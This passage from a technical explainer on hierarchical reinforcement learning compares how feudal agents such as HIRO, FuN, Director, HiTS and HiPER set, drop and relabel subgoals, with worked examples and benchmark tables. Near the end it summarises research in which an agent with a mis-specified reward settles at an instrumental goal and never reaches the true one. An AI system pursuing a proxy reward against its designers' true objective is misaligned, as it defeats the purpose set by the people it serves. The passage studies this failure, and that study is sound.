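| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

Only Ant Fall shows a clear benefit. In that task, a small error in pushing the block can make the target unreachable, so reliability matters a lot. On the other two tasks, the differences are well within the margin of error. The baselines are also weak. HIRO scores far lower on Ant Fall and Ant Push than it did in Nachum and colleagues' own tests, although their runs were twice as long and they reported scores from the best policy found.

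The length of the goal interval, c, also mattered. In Ant Maze, the agent finished fastest with c = 10 and learned about as well with c = 20, but learning became unstable at c = 50 and above.

A low variance doesn't mean that the worker can reach the subgoal. A worker that always stops at the wall below (0, 4) is perfectly predictable, so the subgoal gets no penalty for uncertainty. S3 has to rely on the adjacency penalty it takes from HRAC to penalize such a subgoal. *S3* mentions that one could instead measure the average distance by which the worker misses its subgoal, which would detect the problem directly, but the experiments use the variance.

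### What a cautious manager may never ask for

All these repairs risk limiting the manager to subgoals the worker can already reach. Under reward hiding, the worker learns mainly from the subgoals it receives and from relabelled versions of its attempts. If the manager stops setting a difficult subgoal, the worker may never get enough practice to learn to reach it.

S3 is especially prone to this problem. Suppose the worker gets through the narrow doorway half the time. The variance is high, so the manager sends it to the junction instead. The worker then stops practising the doorway, so its success rate stays at one half and the variance stays high. In theory, the bonus may leave the best policy unchanged, but the agent still has to collect the experience needed to find it. *S3* does report that its worker kept making progress towards its subgoals in Ant Push instead of staying in place,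 which would have been the most predictable behaviour.

HRAC is less strict, because it allows any subgoal that some earlier version of the worker reached within k steps, even if the latest version can't. The region of allowed subgoals can also grow, since one chance success is enough to mark two places as adjacent. But if no version of the worker has ever gone round the wall within k steps, the penalty discourages the manager from choosing subgoals on the other side.

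Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their failure records can make the manager too conservative. To counter this, they add a separate exploration policy that picks with equal probability between the final goal, the subgoal the manager currently rates highest, and a rarely visited part of the map. This policy chooses all the subgoals at first, and its share then falls to 20%. The agent did worse without the policy.

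Hierarchical Actor-Critic addresses this problem through how it values subgoals. If the robot has once gotten around the wall in 12 moves, the hindsight record keeps the value of (0, 4) fairly high, even while the worker fails most of its tests. The manager can then keep setting (0, 4) as the subgoal until the worker learns the way.

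## What happens when a subgoal goes stale?

A worker that earns only goal reward keeps pursuing a stale subgoal until some rule replaces it. A subgoal can go stale because the world changes while the worker is on its way, though a short goal interval limits the damage to a few steps. A subgoal in the manager's memory can also go stale because the worker has since learned to respond to it differently. Finally, the task may change, in which case the manager keeps setting the wrong subgoals until it learns the new task, however short the interval is.

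### The parcel disappears on the way

Suppose the delivery robot's manager sends it to the mail room with a goal interval of ten steps, and someone removes the parcel after the third step. HIRO keeps the target in the same place until the interval ends, so the robot spends the remaining seven steps walking to the mail room or waiting there.

If the change comes after step k, the worker has c − k steps left on the old target. If it is equally likely to come after any of the c steps, the average is

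(1/c) Σ (c − k) = (c − 1)/2, summed over k = 1 to c.

That is 4.5 steps for c = 10 and 24.5 steps for c = 50. An episode in HIRO's ant tasks lasts up to 500 steps, so a loss of 4.5 steps is small unless the ant does something in that time that it can't undo, such as pushing a block the wrong way.

This calculation assumes the manager detects the change at its next decision. If the state doesn't show whether the parcel is still in the mail room, the manager will probably choose the mail room again.

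### FuN's worker on a constant direction

FuN's worker can follow one direction for much longer than its manager would normally keep giving it. In the Seaquest test described earlier, one recorded direction shaped the submarine's behaviour for a whole episode.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar demonstration in a water maze, a circular pool with a hidden platform. The agent gets a reward for stepping on the platform and then starts again from a random place. The researchers picked random directions and held each constant for 200 steps, 20 times FuN's usual c. Each direction produced its own steady pattern of movement from the starting point.

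Both demonstrations show that the worker's behaviour persists as long as its instruction does. They were meant to show the worker's learned behaviours, not to test failure, so they don't measure how much a stale direction reduces reward. The worker also appears to be the standard one, which earns the task reward too.

In normal play, an old direction fades gradually because FuN's worker responds to the sum of the last c directions. Suppose c is ten and the manager changes its direction from east to west. About five steps later, the sum contains equal numbers of east and west directions, which cancel out. The worker's linear map then produces only zeros, so every action gets the same score and the worker acts at random. The old direction disappears from the sum about ten steps after the change.

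The goal reward also depends on the last ten directions, so it lags in the same way. Five steps after the change, half of its terms still reward moving east.

### Stopping on a count or on success

HIRO ends a subgoal after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the subgoal is still useful. In Levy and colleagues' Hierarchical Actor-Critic, a level stops after H attempts, or earlier if the agent reaches that level's goal or any higher level's goal.

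Suppose the robot's task is to reach the mail room, and the manager sends it to a junction further along the corridor. If the robot enters the mail room on the way, the loop stops at once and the robot doesn't have to go on to the junction.

The same rule doesn't help if someone locks the mail room. The robot hasn't reached any goal, so the worker keeps heading for the junction until it arrives or runs out of attempts. If the top level of a three-level agent sets a subgoal that lasts 100 moves, a change at a random point would leave an average of 49.5 moves on the stale subgoal, although the middle level could still change its own subgoals in that time.

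Multi² leaves the decision to its worker, which doesn't see the overall task and so may be unable to detect that an unfinished subgoal is no longer useful.

### Subgoals with a deadline

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021), the manager chooses both a subgoal and when the worker should reach it. The agent, HiTS, uses subgoals of the form (g, Δt), where Δt is the number of steps until the deadline. This number falls by 1 at every step, and the manager sets a new subgoal when it reaches 0.

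The worker gets a reward of 1 if it is close enough to the subgoal g at the deadline, and 0 otherwise. A worker that arrives early gets no reward unless it is still there at the deadline. The manager gets the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each subgoal it sets, which discourages it from setting a new one at every step.

Gürtler and colleagues designed HiTS for environments with moving parts that the agent doesn't control. Suppose a robot has to go through an automatic door that opens only at step 20. Early in training, the worker takes 20 steps to get there, so the subgoal "go to the door" happens to work. Later it takes only 12 steps and arrives while the door is still shut. The manager then has to find other subgoals to fill the time, and change them whenever the worker gets faster. The subgoal "be at the door in 20 steps" avoids this problem.

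They compared HiTS with Hierarchical Actor-Critic and with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method without a hierarchy, in three new environments:

- *Platforms*: the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment so that it can use it later. HiTS reached a success rate of about 86%, while Hierarchical Actor-Critic stopped improving at about 40% and Soft Actor-Critic made no progress.
- *Drawbridge*: a ship that can't brake has to unfurl its sails in time to pass just after a bridge opens. Soft Actor-Critic learned to unfurl them immediately and never found the best timing. Hierarchical Actor-Critic did even worse, but HiTS learned to wait.
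- *Tennis2D*: a robot arm has to hit a ball into a target area. Hierarchical Actor-Critic returned a few balls at first, then got worse after about 1.5 million steps as its worker became faster. HiTS succeeded about 40% of the time within 20 million steps.

HiTS's success rates on Platforms and Tennis2D varied a lot between runs, so these averages are rough. The pattern still fits the explanation that a faster worker disrupts its manager's timing.

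Gürtler and colleagues also tested a version of Hierarchical Actor-Critic in which each subgoal included a time in the episode, but the stopping rule was unchanged. A worker that missed the time could no longer succeed, yet it kept trying until it ran out of attempts. On Platforms, this agent did worse than ordinary Hierarchical Actor-Critic, so adding the time did not help by itself. HiTS ends each subgoal at the deadline, and it also gives the worker the time left instead of the time in the episode.

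Deadlines work best for changes the manager can predict. If someone unexpectedly takes the parcel, HiTS's worker continues until its deadline. The manager can reduce this delay by setting shorter deadlines, but it is then penalized more often. In Tennis2D, the manager learned to set more subgoals around the moment the racket hits the ball, when precise control matters most.

### HiPER decides at every turn

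A more flexible rule is to check at every step whether the current subgoal is still worth pursuing. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this. At each turn, the model writes "keep" or "switch", then the subgoal, then an action. If it writes "keep", it must copy the old subgoal exactly.

The training signal for this decision depends on two estimates of future task reward:

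signal = (q − β) × (V_new − V_current).

V_new is the estimate if the model chooses a new subgoal, and V_current is the estimate if it keeps the old one. β is the model's probability of switching, and q is 1 if it switched and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose V_new is 6, V_current is 4 and β is 0.3. If the model switches, the signal is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which makes switching more likely in similar situations. If it keeps the subgoal, the signal is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, which makes keeping it less likely.

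HiPER uses the same model to write the subgoals and the actions. That model sees the overall task and learns all its decisions from the task reward. It gets no separate reward for reaching a subgoal, so it has no incentive to finish one that has become useless.

However, a manager could use the same decision rule with a worker that earns only goal reward, comparing the same two estimates to decide whether to interrupt it. Liu and Jing recommend letting the manager choose freely at every step after training, which would also let it drop a stale subgoal immediately.

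Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 97.4% of the household tasks and 83.3% of the shopping tasks. The best earlier method, GiGPO, scored 90.8% and 75.2%.

To find out how much of this came from the keep-or-switch format, Peng and colleagues trained other methods with the same format. These are the success rates on ALFWorld with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters:

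| Training method | Ordinary format | Keep-or-switch format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

The format helped PPO, a standard method that HiPER builds on, by 13 points and GiGPO by about 4, but it didn't help GRPO. HiPER scored 4.2 points higher than GiGPO with the same format, averaged over only three runs.

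HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward whenever the model keeps its subgoal. Peng and colleagues added the penalty to encourage the model to try new subgoals and to prevent it from keeping one for a whole episode. It made a large difference:

| Penalty for keeping a subgoal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ALFWorld | 76.6% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

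Without the penalty, HiPER did worse than PPO with the same format, which also had none. The ability to switch subgoals is therefore not enough unless training also pushes the model to use it. The result fits the idea that the model otherwise keeps its subgoals for too long, but success rates alone can't confirm this.

HiTS penalizes its manager each time it sets a new subgoal, while HiPER penalizes its model each time it keeps the old one. These penalties address two problems that Nachum and colleagues describe in option-critic, where the upper level often learns either to switch lower policies at every step or to use the same one for the whole episode.

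In one of HiPER's shopping episodes, the model opened the page for a T-shirt and, in response to the new information, revised its subgoal to prioritise the colour "bright aqua". The benchmarks don't measure how quickly HiPER drops a subgoal after an unexpected change in the world.

| Agent | What ends a subgoal | What the agent does if the parcel disappears |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO | A fixed number of steps | Continues until the interval ends |
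| FuN | New directions gradually replace old ones | Follows a mixture of old and new directions for about c steps |
| Hierarchical Actor-Critic | Success at any level, or H attempts | Continues until it reaches the subgoal or runs out of attempts |
| HiTS | A deadline set by the manager | Continues until the deadline |
| HiPER | A learned decision at every turn | Can switch at the next turn |

### Old subgoals in the manager's memory

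The Tennis2D result shows that a subgoal can stop working because the worker has changed. The same change also makes the records in the manager's replay buffer outdated. HIRO corrects for this by relabelling, which replaces the stored subgoal with one that would make the current worker behave roughly as the old worker did.

For this purpose, each of the manager's records also contains the states and the worker's actions from all c steps. Before training on a record, HIRO follows this procedure:

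1. It collects ten candidate subgoals. The first is the original one, and the second is the change in position that the worker actually achieved. The other eight are random variations on the second, usually within about 5 units of it along each horizontal axis in the ant tasks.
2. For each candidate, it uses the update h to work out what the subgoal would have been at every step.
3. It calculates which action the current worker would choose at each recorded state with that subgoal.
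4. It scores the candidate by how closely those actions match the recorded ones.
5. It replaces the original subgoal with the candidate that has the highest score.

The score, apart from a constant, is

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²,

where aᵢ is the recorded action at step i, g̃ᵢ is the candidate subgoal at that step, and μ gives the current worker's action. A score of 0 means that all the actions match. The recorded states and the task reward stay the same, because they describe what really happened.

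Suppose the goal interval is four steps and the manager once told the robot to go four cells east. The untrained worker went east twice and then waited twice, so its positions before the four moves were 0, 1, 2 and 2. The current worker is better but tends to stop one cell short of its target. If a move east is the vector (1, 0) and waiting is (0, 0), each step where one worker moves east and the other waits lowers the score by ½.

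| Candidate subgoal | Current worker's moves at the recorded positions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells east | east, east, east, east | −1 |
| 3 cells east | east, east, wait, wait | 0 |
| 2 cells east | east, wait, wait, wait | −½ |

HIRO stores the subgoal as "three cells east" because the current worker, given that instruction, would end up two cells east. Hierarchical Actor-Critic, using hindsight actions, would store "two cells east" because the robot ended up there.

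Levy and colleagues explain that HIRO values a subgoal by what the current worker would do, while their method values it by what a perfect worker would do. They argue that HIRO's manager may therefore be unable to learn a useful policy until the worker has finished learning. In the example, the new label becomes wrong as soon as the worker learns to go all the way to its target. HIRO then has to relabel the record again, and Gürtler and colleagues point out that its random candidates add noise each time.

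Storing the place the worker reached avoids this repetition and hides how well the worker moved, but in a changing environment the record still depends on how long the worker took. For the same subgoal of reaching the automatic door, the record shows an open door if the worker took 20 steps and a closed one if it took 12. Gürtler and colleagues prove that adding the time to the subgoal removes this inconsistency if the agent has no influence on the moving parts of the environment. Their practical agent doesn't meet the proof's conditions exactly, because it also tests subgoals as Hierarchical Actor-Critic does.

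Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original subgoal and weighting each record by how likely the current worker is to take the recorded actions, compared with the old worker. The weight is a product of one ratio per step, so small differences compound. Ten ratios of 0.8 give a weight of about 0.11, while ten of 1.25 give about 9.3. The method is unbiased in theory, but the weights varied too much for it to work well.

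To measure the benefit of relabelling, Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO without it. The agent still did quite well on the easier tasks but did clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. This may be because both tasks depend on pushing a block correctly, so a small change in how the worker responds to a subgoal can decide whether the ant succeeds.

HIRO applies relabelling to past experience, so relabelling affects only what the manager learns and can't shorten the time a worker spends on a stale subgoal.

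### When the task or the manager changes

A change of task can keep subgoals stale for much longer than one goal interval. Suppose parcels now go to a different office, but the manager's estimate for the old office is still 1 and its estimate for the new one is 0.2. Each trip to the old office earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the same simplifications as in the marker example, the old estimate falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and drops below 0.2 after 16 commands, or 160 steps with a goal interval of ten.

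As with the marker, deciding more often doesn't solve this problem, and a frozen manager never corrects its estimate. HiPER's keep-or-switch decision has a similar weakness, because the model learned it from rewards for the old tasks. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal in their maze, the system was similarly slow to stop searching the old location.

A trained worker placed under a different manager also may not be able to interpret the new manager's subgoals. HIRO's subgoals are changes in position and posture, so they mean the same thing whichever manager sets them, though the worker may still be bad at reaching them if its old manager rarely set similar ones. FuN's subgoals are directions that have meaning only in the state space its own manager learned. A separately trained manager would probably use the same numbers for different directions, and the worker would respond incorrectly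 until it learned their new meaning.

Nachum and colleagues' test with a frozen worker, described earlier, comes close to this situation. But its manager trained with that worker from the start and had never adapted to another, so the test doesn't show what happens when a manager and a worker with different training histories are combined.

Another experiment in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* changed how often the agent chose actions while keeping the task the same. Atari agents usually repeat each action four times. The researchers trained a FuN agent this way, then removed the repetition, multiplied c by four so that the manager's directions covered the same amount of game time, and continued training. The transferred agent did much better than FuN agents trained from scratch, and better than a transferred agent without a hierarchy. Much of what the two levels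 had learned evidently remained useful, but both could adapt during the new training.

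## Does it help to let the worker see the task reward?

Letting the worker earn the task reward on top of its goal reward improved results in both FuN and Director. In Ahilan and Dayan's experiments with teams of agents, rewarding workers only for the task did far worse than rewarding them for their subgoals, except in the easiest cases. A worker that earns both rewards can make up for a poor subgoal, but it can also ignore a good one, which makes it harder for the manager to learn which subgoals are worth setting. Some designs avoid this by giving the worker only part of the task reward, such as its penalties.

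### Adding the task reward in FuN and Director

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* compares the standard agent with the purely feudal version, whose worker earns only the goal reward. It also tests three other changes:

- The manager sets fixed points as subgoals instead of directions.
- The manager learns by a standard policy gradient instead of FuN's own update.
- The worker earns no goal reward, and the manager learns from training signals passed back through the worker, so the whole agent learns from the task reward alone.

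The purely feudal version did better than these three but worse than the standard agent. The paper concludes that the worker benefits from experiencing the task reward. The results also suggest that removing the goal reward hurts performance more than removing the task reward, although the manager also learned differently in the version without a goal reward. Each curve averages the best five of 100 experiments with randomly drawn settings, so it shows what a version can achieve with good settings. A typical run may have done much worse.

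A further test varied α, the weight on the goal return, between 0 and 1. On the Atari games Gravitar and Amidar, agents with a higher α clearly tended to score higher after 200 million steps. On other games, the best value could be below 1. The paper describes both Gravitar and Amidar as requiring long-term reasoning, so following the manager's goals may matter more when a task rewards planning ahead, but two games are too few to establish this. The test only compares different amounts of goal reward added to the full task reward, so it can't show what happens without the task reward.

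Hafner and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Director, between the standard worker and the version that also earns the task return at half weight. They expected the second worker to fill in details that the manager's subgoals were too coarse to specify.

The standard version of Director learned to perform well across Atari games, simulated robot control, 3D mazes and the survival game Crafter. Hafner and colleagues write that the task reward was "not as important as expected" for the worker, but it did help. With both rewards, Director matched DreamerV2, the non-hierarchical agent it is built on, and beat it on some of the 20 control tasks. It also had a higher median score than DreamerV2, relative to human players, across 55 Atari games.

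These tasks mostly need little long-term reasoning, and DreamerV2 does well on them without a manager. Hafner and colleagues' criticism of FuN therefore also applies to their second version. If the worker receives the task reward and the agent only matches one without a hierarchy, the score doesn't show that the manager contributed anything. The stronger evidence for Director's manager comes from the ant mazes and the coloured pads, where the standard worker succeeded without any task reward.

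Hafner and colleagues also tested which level should earn the bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In the ant maze, the agent needed the bonus at the manager's level, but giving it to the worker as well made the results worse because the ant's leg movements became too chaotic.

### What a worker with both rewards can correct

Whether a worker corrects a bad subgoal depends on the relative size of its two rewards. In the earlier example, the manager sends the robot to a useless marker five cells west instead of a charger five cells east. With HIRO's distance reward, obeying earns −10 over ten steps. Going to the charger earns −90 because it takes the robot away from its subgoal, plus the task reward of 3 for charging.

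If both rewards have a weight of 1, the worker still obeys, so seeing the task reward changes nothing. The task reward would need a weight of about 27 for the charger to become the better choice. But if the worker earned only a single reward of 1, for reaching its subgoal, equal weights would send it to the charger. Director reduces this problem by dividing each return by its recent standard deviation before applying the weights, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger.

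Correcting the subgoal gets the robot charged, but as shown earlier, the manager then credits the marker with the reward and may never learn that the marker is useless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that any agent has to work out which step led to a reward, but a hierarchy also has to work out whether a bad result came from a poor subgoal or poor execution. If the worker sometimes disobeys for the sake of the task, a good result can also come about despite the subgoal.

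Subgoals may also lose their meaning. If "go to the marker" sometimes results in a trip to the charger, the manager can no longer use it to send the worker to a particular place. For this reason, FuN doesn't train its manager through the worker. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* argues that doing so would turn the subgoals into mere internal signals. Jameson's worker, which earned only the task reward, learned to ignore its manager's plans.

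Seeing the task reward may also make the worker's skills less useful for other tasks. If parcels start going to a different office, a worker that earned part of the delivery reward will still have value estimates that favor turning in at the old one. Flat Q-learning had the same problem when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal in their maze. The FuN and Director comparisons scored each agent on the task it had trained on, so they would not reveal this problem.

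### Subgoals against a shared reward

The simplest way to prevent a conflict between manager and worker is to give both the same reward. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes the choice between shared and individual rewards in a formal model of a manager agent that assigns work to people and AI systems. A worker whose reward depends on its own assignments might put them ahead of the overall goal. If everyone has the same reward, the setting becomes purely cooperative.

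A shared reward can still make learning much harder. Ahilan and Dayan found this when they varied the number of listeners and landmarks in the test described earlier, where a speaker tells listeners which landmark to approach. The task reward depended on how far the listeners were from their true targets, and in the feudal version only the speaker received it.

Ahilan and Dayan compared this with two methods in which all the agents shared the task reward. DDPG trained each agent separately, while MADDPG used all the agents' observations and actions to estimate values for each agent during training. The table shows the mean reward per episode after 100,000 training episodes. Values closer to zero are better.

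| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

With one listener and three or six landmarks, MADDPG did as well as the feudal agents or slightly better, and with three landmarks it learned in less than half the time. The feudal agents gained an advantage as the number of landmarks or listeners grew. With ten listeners, both shared-reward methods did worse than a policy that walks to the middle of the six landmarks and scores −18.95.

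One likely reason is that Ahilan and Dayan divided the shared reward by the number of listeners. With ten listeners, each one's own distance accounts for only a tenth of its reward, and the rest depends on where the others go. A feudal listener's reward depends only on its own distance.

Ahilan and Dayan use a small game to illustrate another reason to hide the task reward from the worker. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The shared reward gives neither player a reason to prefer A to B, so their choices may keep matching. In the feudal version, one player is the manager and can announce that the other, the worker, will earn 1 for choosing A, whatever the manager does. The worker then always chooses A, so the manager can always earn 1 by choosing B. The worker is easier to plan around because it doesn't respond to the shared reward.

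Hiding the reward was not enough to produce these gains. The speaker also repeated each message for eight steps. When Ahilan and Dayan removed the repetition, the feudal agents did only about as well as MADDPG. Repeating messages did not help MADDPG. Training the listeners before the speaker also helped, but the feudal agents beat both alternatives even without it.

Ahilan and Dayan say their method performs well given an adequate set of subgoals. The set in this experiment was ideal because it included every listener's true target. No listener earned both rewards. The experiment shows that goal reward alone can be much better than task reward alone, which is compatible with FuN and Director doing best with both.

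### Rewarding the worker for the manager's progress

A worker can also learn from the task reward indirectly, through the manager's value estimates. This is the approach of Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*. Their manager doesn't set a place to reach. It picks one of six numbered skills, which the worker carries out for k steps. The worker's reward at each of those steps is

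r = (R + γV(s′) − V(s)) / k.

R is the task reward collected over the k steps, V is the manager's estimate of future task reward, and s and s′ are the states at the start and end of those steps. The expression in brackets is the *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than the manager expected.

Suppose the delivery robot starts at a cell that the manager values at 0.50 and, ten steps later, is at a cell valued at 0.60 without having delivered anything. With a discount of 0.99, the advantage is 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.094, so the worker earns 0.0094 for each step. If the robot had ended at a cell valued at 0.40, the worker would have earned −0.0104 per step. All ten steps earn the same amount, even if only one of them caused the change in value.

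Li and colleagues prove that this reward leads the worker to improve the whole agent. If the manager makes decisions i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the discounted sum of its advantages is

Σ γⁱ(Rᵢ + γV(sᵢ₊₁) − V(sᵢ)) = Σ γⁱRᵢ − V(s₀).

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This leaves the task return minus the old estimate for the starting state. The worker can't change that estimate, so it can increase the sum only by increasing the task return.

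The proof requires discounts close to 1, a k that isn't too large, and a learning method that improves each level's objective at every update. It also assumes that one level stays fixed while the other learns. In practice, Li and colleagues trained both levels on the same batches of experience. In their ant maze, this was about twice as fast as alternating between the levels and reached the same success rate. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to teams, where each worker's reward is the advantage of the sub-manager above it, and proves a similar result under similar conditions.

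This design loses the main benefit Dayan and Hinton wanted from reward hiding, which was that workers could learn before their manager knew anything. If the manager overvalues the area around the painted marker, the worker earns reward for going there and learns the manager's mistake. Li and colleagues therefore start with skills pretrained with another method, and they report that the choice of method dramatically affects performance.

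Li and colleagues also limit what the worker can observe. In the ant maze, the worker can observe the ant's body but not the walls or the goal, which only the manager can detect. They say this restriction keeps the worker to basic movements and stops the agent from relying on one skill for everything. A worker that can't detect the goal can't solve the maze by itself, even if its reward depends on reaching the goal.

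The agent learned faster and reached better results than one with the same initial skills frozen, which shows that adapting the skills to the task helped. The comparison covered an ant maze, a maze for a simulated swimmer, and a version of Ant Gather, with five runs per task. In the swimmer maze, the adapting agent's success rate reached almost 100% in fewer than 200 training rounds. The results don't show that the advantage is a better reward than distance to a subgoal, because HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which use that distance as a reward, couldn't measure it properly in the ant maze without the ant's coordinates.

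The trained skills also transferred when Li and colleagues moved the ant's worker to a mirrored maze and a spiral maze. In both, the worker learned significantly faster with a new manager than an agent starting from scratch. Moving the manager too gave the agent a head start, especially in the spiral maze, where the route resembles the original one. A worker exposed to the task through the reward can therefore still transfer to new mazes, at least if its inputs contain nothing specific to the old one.

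### Including the worker's success in the manager's objective

Kreidieh's approach connects the two levels in the opposite direction. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, keep the task reward hidden from the worker and add the worker's goal return to what the manager maximises:

new manager objective = task return + λ × worker's goal return.

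In this design, the manager receives a training signal through the worker's network in addition to the task return. The signal indicates how a small change to the subgoal would affect the worker's success. This helps distinguish a bad subgoal from one that was too hard for the worker, since both produce a low task return in an ordinary hierarchy.

The weight λ has to be small. Suppose the manager can send the robot to the charger, which earns a task reward of 3 but gives the worker a goal reward of −10, or tell it to stay where it is, which makes both rewards 0. With λ = 0.01, the charger is worth 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so the manager chooses it. With λ = 0.5, the charger is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the manager does better by telling the robot to stay. The earlier discussion of unreachable subgoals described this danger of a cautious manager.

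Kreidieh and colleagues used values of λ from 0.005 to 0.02 and compared the method with the same agent at λ = 0, a cleaner test than most comparisons between hierarchical agents. On their version of Ant Gather, the best average score over ten runs was 4.10 with the added term and 3.04 without it. In a traffic task, where automated cars try to break up stop-and-go waves on a highway, the scores were 4,546 with the term and 3,852 without it. The term made almost no difference on the easiest ant maze, which only required walking forward.

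Very small values of λ improved the worker's goal reward in Ant Gather without noticeably affecting task performance. Moderate values slowed learning at first but led to better results later. Large values slowed learning further or stopped it, and did little to help the worker reach its subgoals. These results show that better coordination between the levels can raise the task score even when the worker never earns the task reward. They don't show whether giving the worker that reward would have helped more.

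### Showing the worker only the penalties

A designer can give the worker the task's penalties but hide its gains, so that the worker has a reason to avoid bombs without being told what the task is for. In the earlier example, the ant lost about 6 in goal reward by going around the bomb, so a penalty of more than about 6 makes the detour the better choice.

Ahilan and Dayan used this arrangement in a second task. Three listeners had to cover three target landmarks while ignoring three decoys, and only the speaker could see which were which. Listeners received a reward of −1 for each collision they were involved in, while collisions did not affect the speaker's reward. The feudal agents covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents trained with MADDPG or DDPG collided over four times as often as the feudal agents. Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that the reward hiding was incomplete.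 MADDPG and DDPG also shared each collision penalty among all the agents, so the methods differed in who was penalized for collisions as well as in who received the task reward.

A recent method does something similar for a single robot. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, build on HRAC, the agent that restricts its manager to nearby subgoals. Their tasks have a cost that is separate from the task reward, equal to 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, with a limit on the total per episode. The worker learns to maximise

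Q(s, a, g) + β × (predicted probability of being safe),

where Q is its expected goal reward and β is a fixed weight. The task reward doesn't appear.

To estimate the probability, the agent uses a learned model to predict where the worker's actions would lead over the next few steps, and a second network classifies the resulting state as safe or unsafe. The agent picks the number of steps at random each time. Adding up the predicted costs of every step instead made training less stable and the agent less safe. Both networks are first trained on 30,000 random steps in the environment.

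The manager learns from the task reward and the costs together. Gorbov and colleagues first tried making it choose only subgoals in safe places, but it sometimes picked a safe place behind an obstacle, which forced the worker into a long detour. They therefore added a penalty for the total cost the manager expects until the end of the episode. The weight on this penalty changes during training:

new weight = max(0, old weight + expected cost − cost limit).

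If the limit is 5 and the manager predicts a cost of 7, the weight rises by 2, and it keeps rising until the manager chooses safer subgoals. The worker also needs its own safety term, because a robot can do something dangerous on the way to a safe subgoal, such as accelerating too hard.

Gorbov and colleagues report that the method succeeds more often than earlier safe reinforcement learning methods on long navigation and manipulation tasks, while staying within the cost limit. The methods differ in several ways, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement comes from letting the worker see the costs.

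A worker that sees penalties but not gains can also be too careful. Suppose the robot's charger is five cells away, and the fourth cell on the only route is wet and carries a penalty. With ten steps and HIRO's distance reward, walking to the charger earns −10 before the penalty, while stopping just short of the wet cell earns −23. The worker therefore stops if the penalty is more than 13. That may be right if charging is worth 3 to the manager. If charging is worth 100, the robot should cross, but the worker still stops because its reward doesn't include the value of charging.

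## Does the worker value its subgoal for its own sake?

Under reward hiding, the worker is rewarded for reaching its subgoal whether or not this helps with the task. This doesn't mean the worker has a lasting drive towards any particular subgoal, because the subgoal is an input that the manager can change. Whether the whole agent keeps pursuing a subgoal that has stopped being useful depends on whether the manager is still learning and can still intervene.

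### The reward treats the subgoal as final

Reaching the mail room is an instrumental goal for the delivery robot's manager, meaning it matters only because it leads to something else. It is a terminal goal in the worker's reward function, which has no term for the parcel, and the task reward never directly changes the worker's weights.

HIRO's and Director's workers were designed to receive goal rewards from the first update. This differs from the usual idea of a means becoming an end, which involves a gradual change, as when a saver starts out wanting a secure retirement and ends up caring only about the bank balance. FuN's standard worker is a different case because it also earns the task reward.

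Rewarding a means can do serious damage in an agent without a manager. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) demonstrates this with three states. The agent earns 0 per step in a common state, −1 at an instrumental goal and a large reward M at a terminal goal. It can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental one, and then it returns to the common state, which is hard to leave.

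Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 98 steps on average. A full round then takes 100 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets the reward at the instrumental goal to 1. Under this reward, a round earns 0.21 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1, so a well-trained agent stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

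Marklund and colleagues prove that a much smaller mistake can have the same effect. In their definition, a reward function confuses means with ends if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V is the value of a state for obtaining future reward, and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. For any fixed β, the agent gets stuck in their example if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

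A feudal worker also earns reward for reaching a state that is only a means to an end, but its subgoal lasts only until the manager sets another. A manager that learns from the true reward would lose 1 for every step the worker spent at the instrumental goal, and could learn to give the worker a new subgoal. The agent in the three-state example has no manager to redirect it.

### The weights hold a skill

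Because the worker has a goal-conditioned policy, its weights hold the skill of reaching subgoals, and the command determines which one it pursues.

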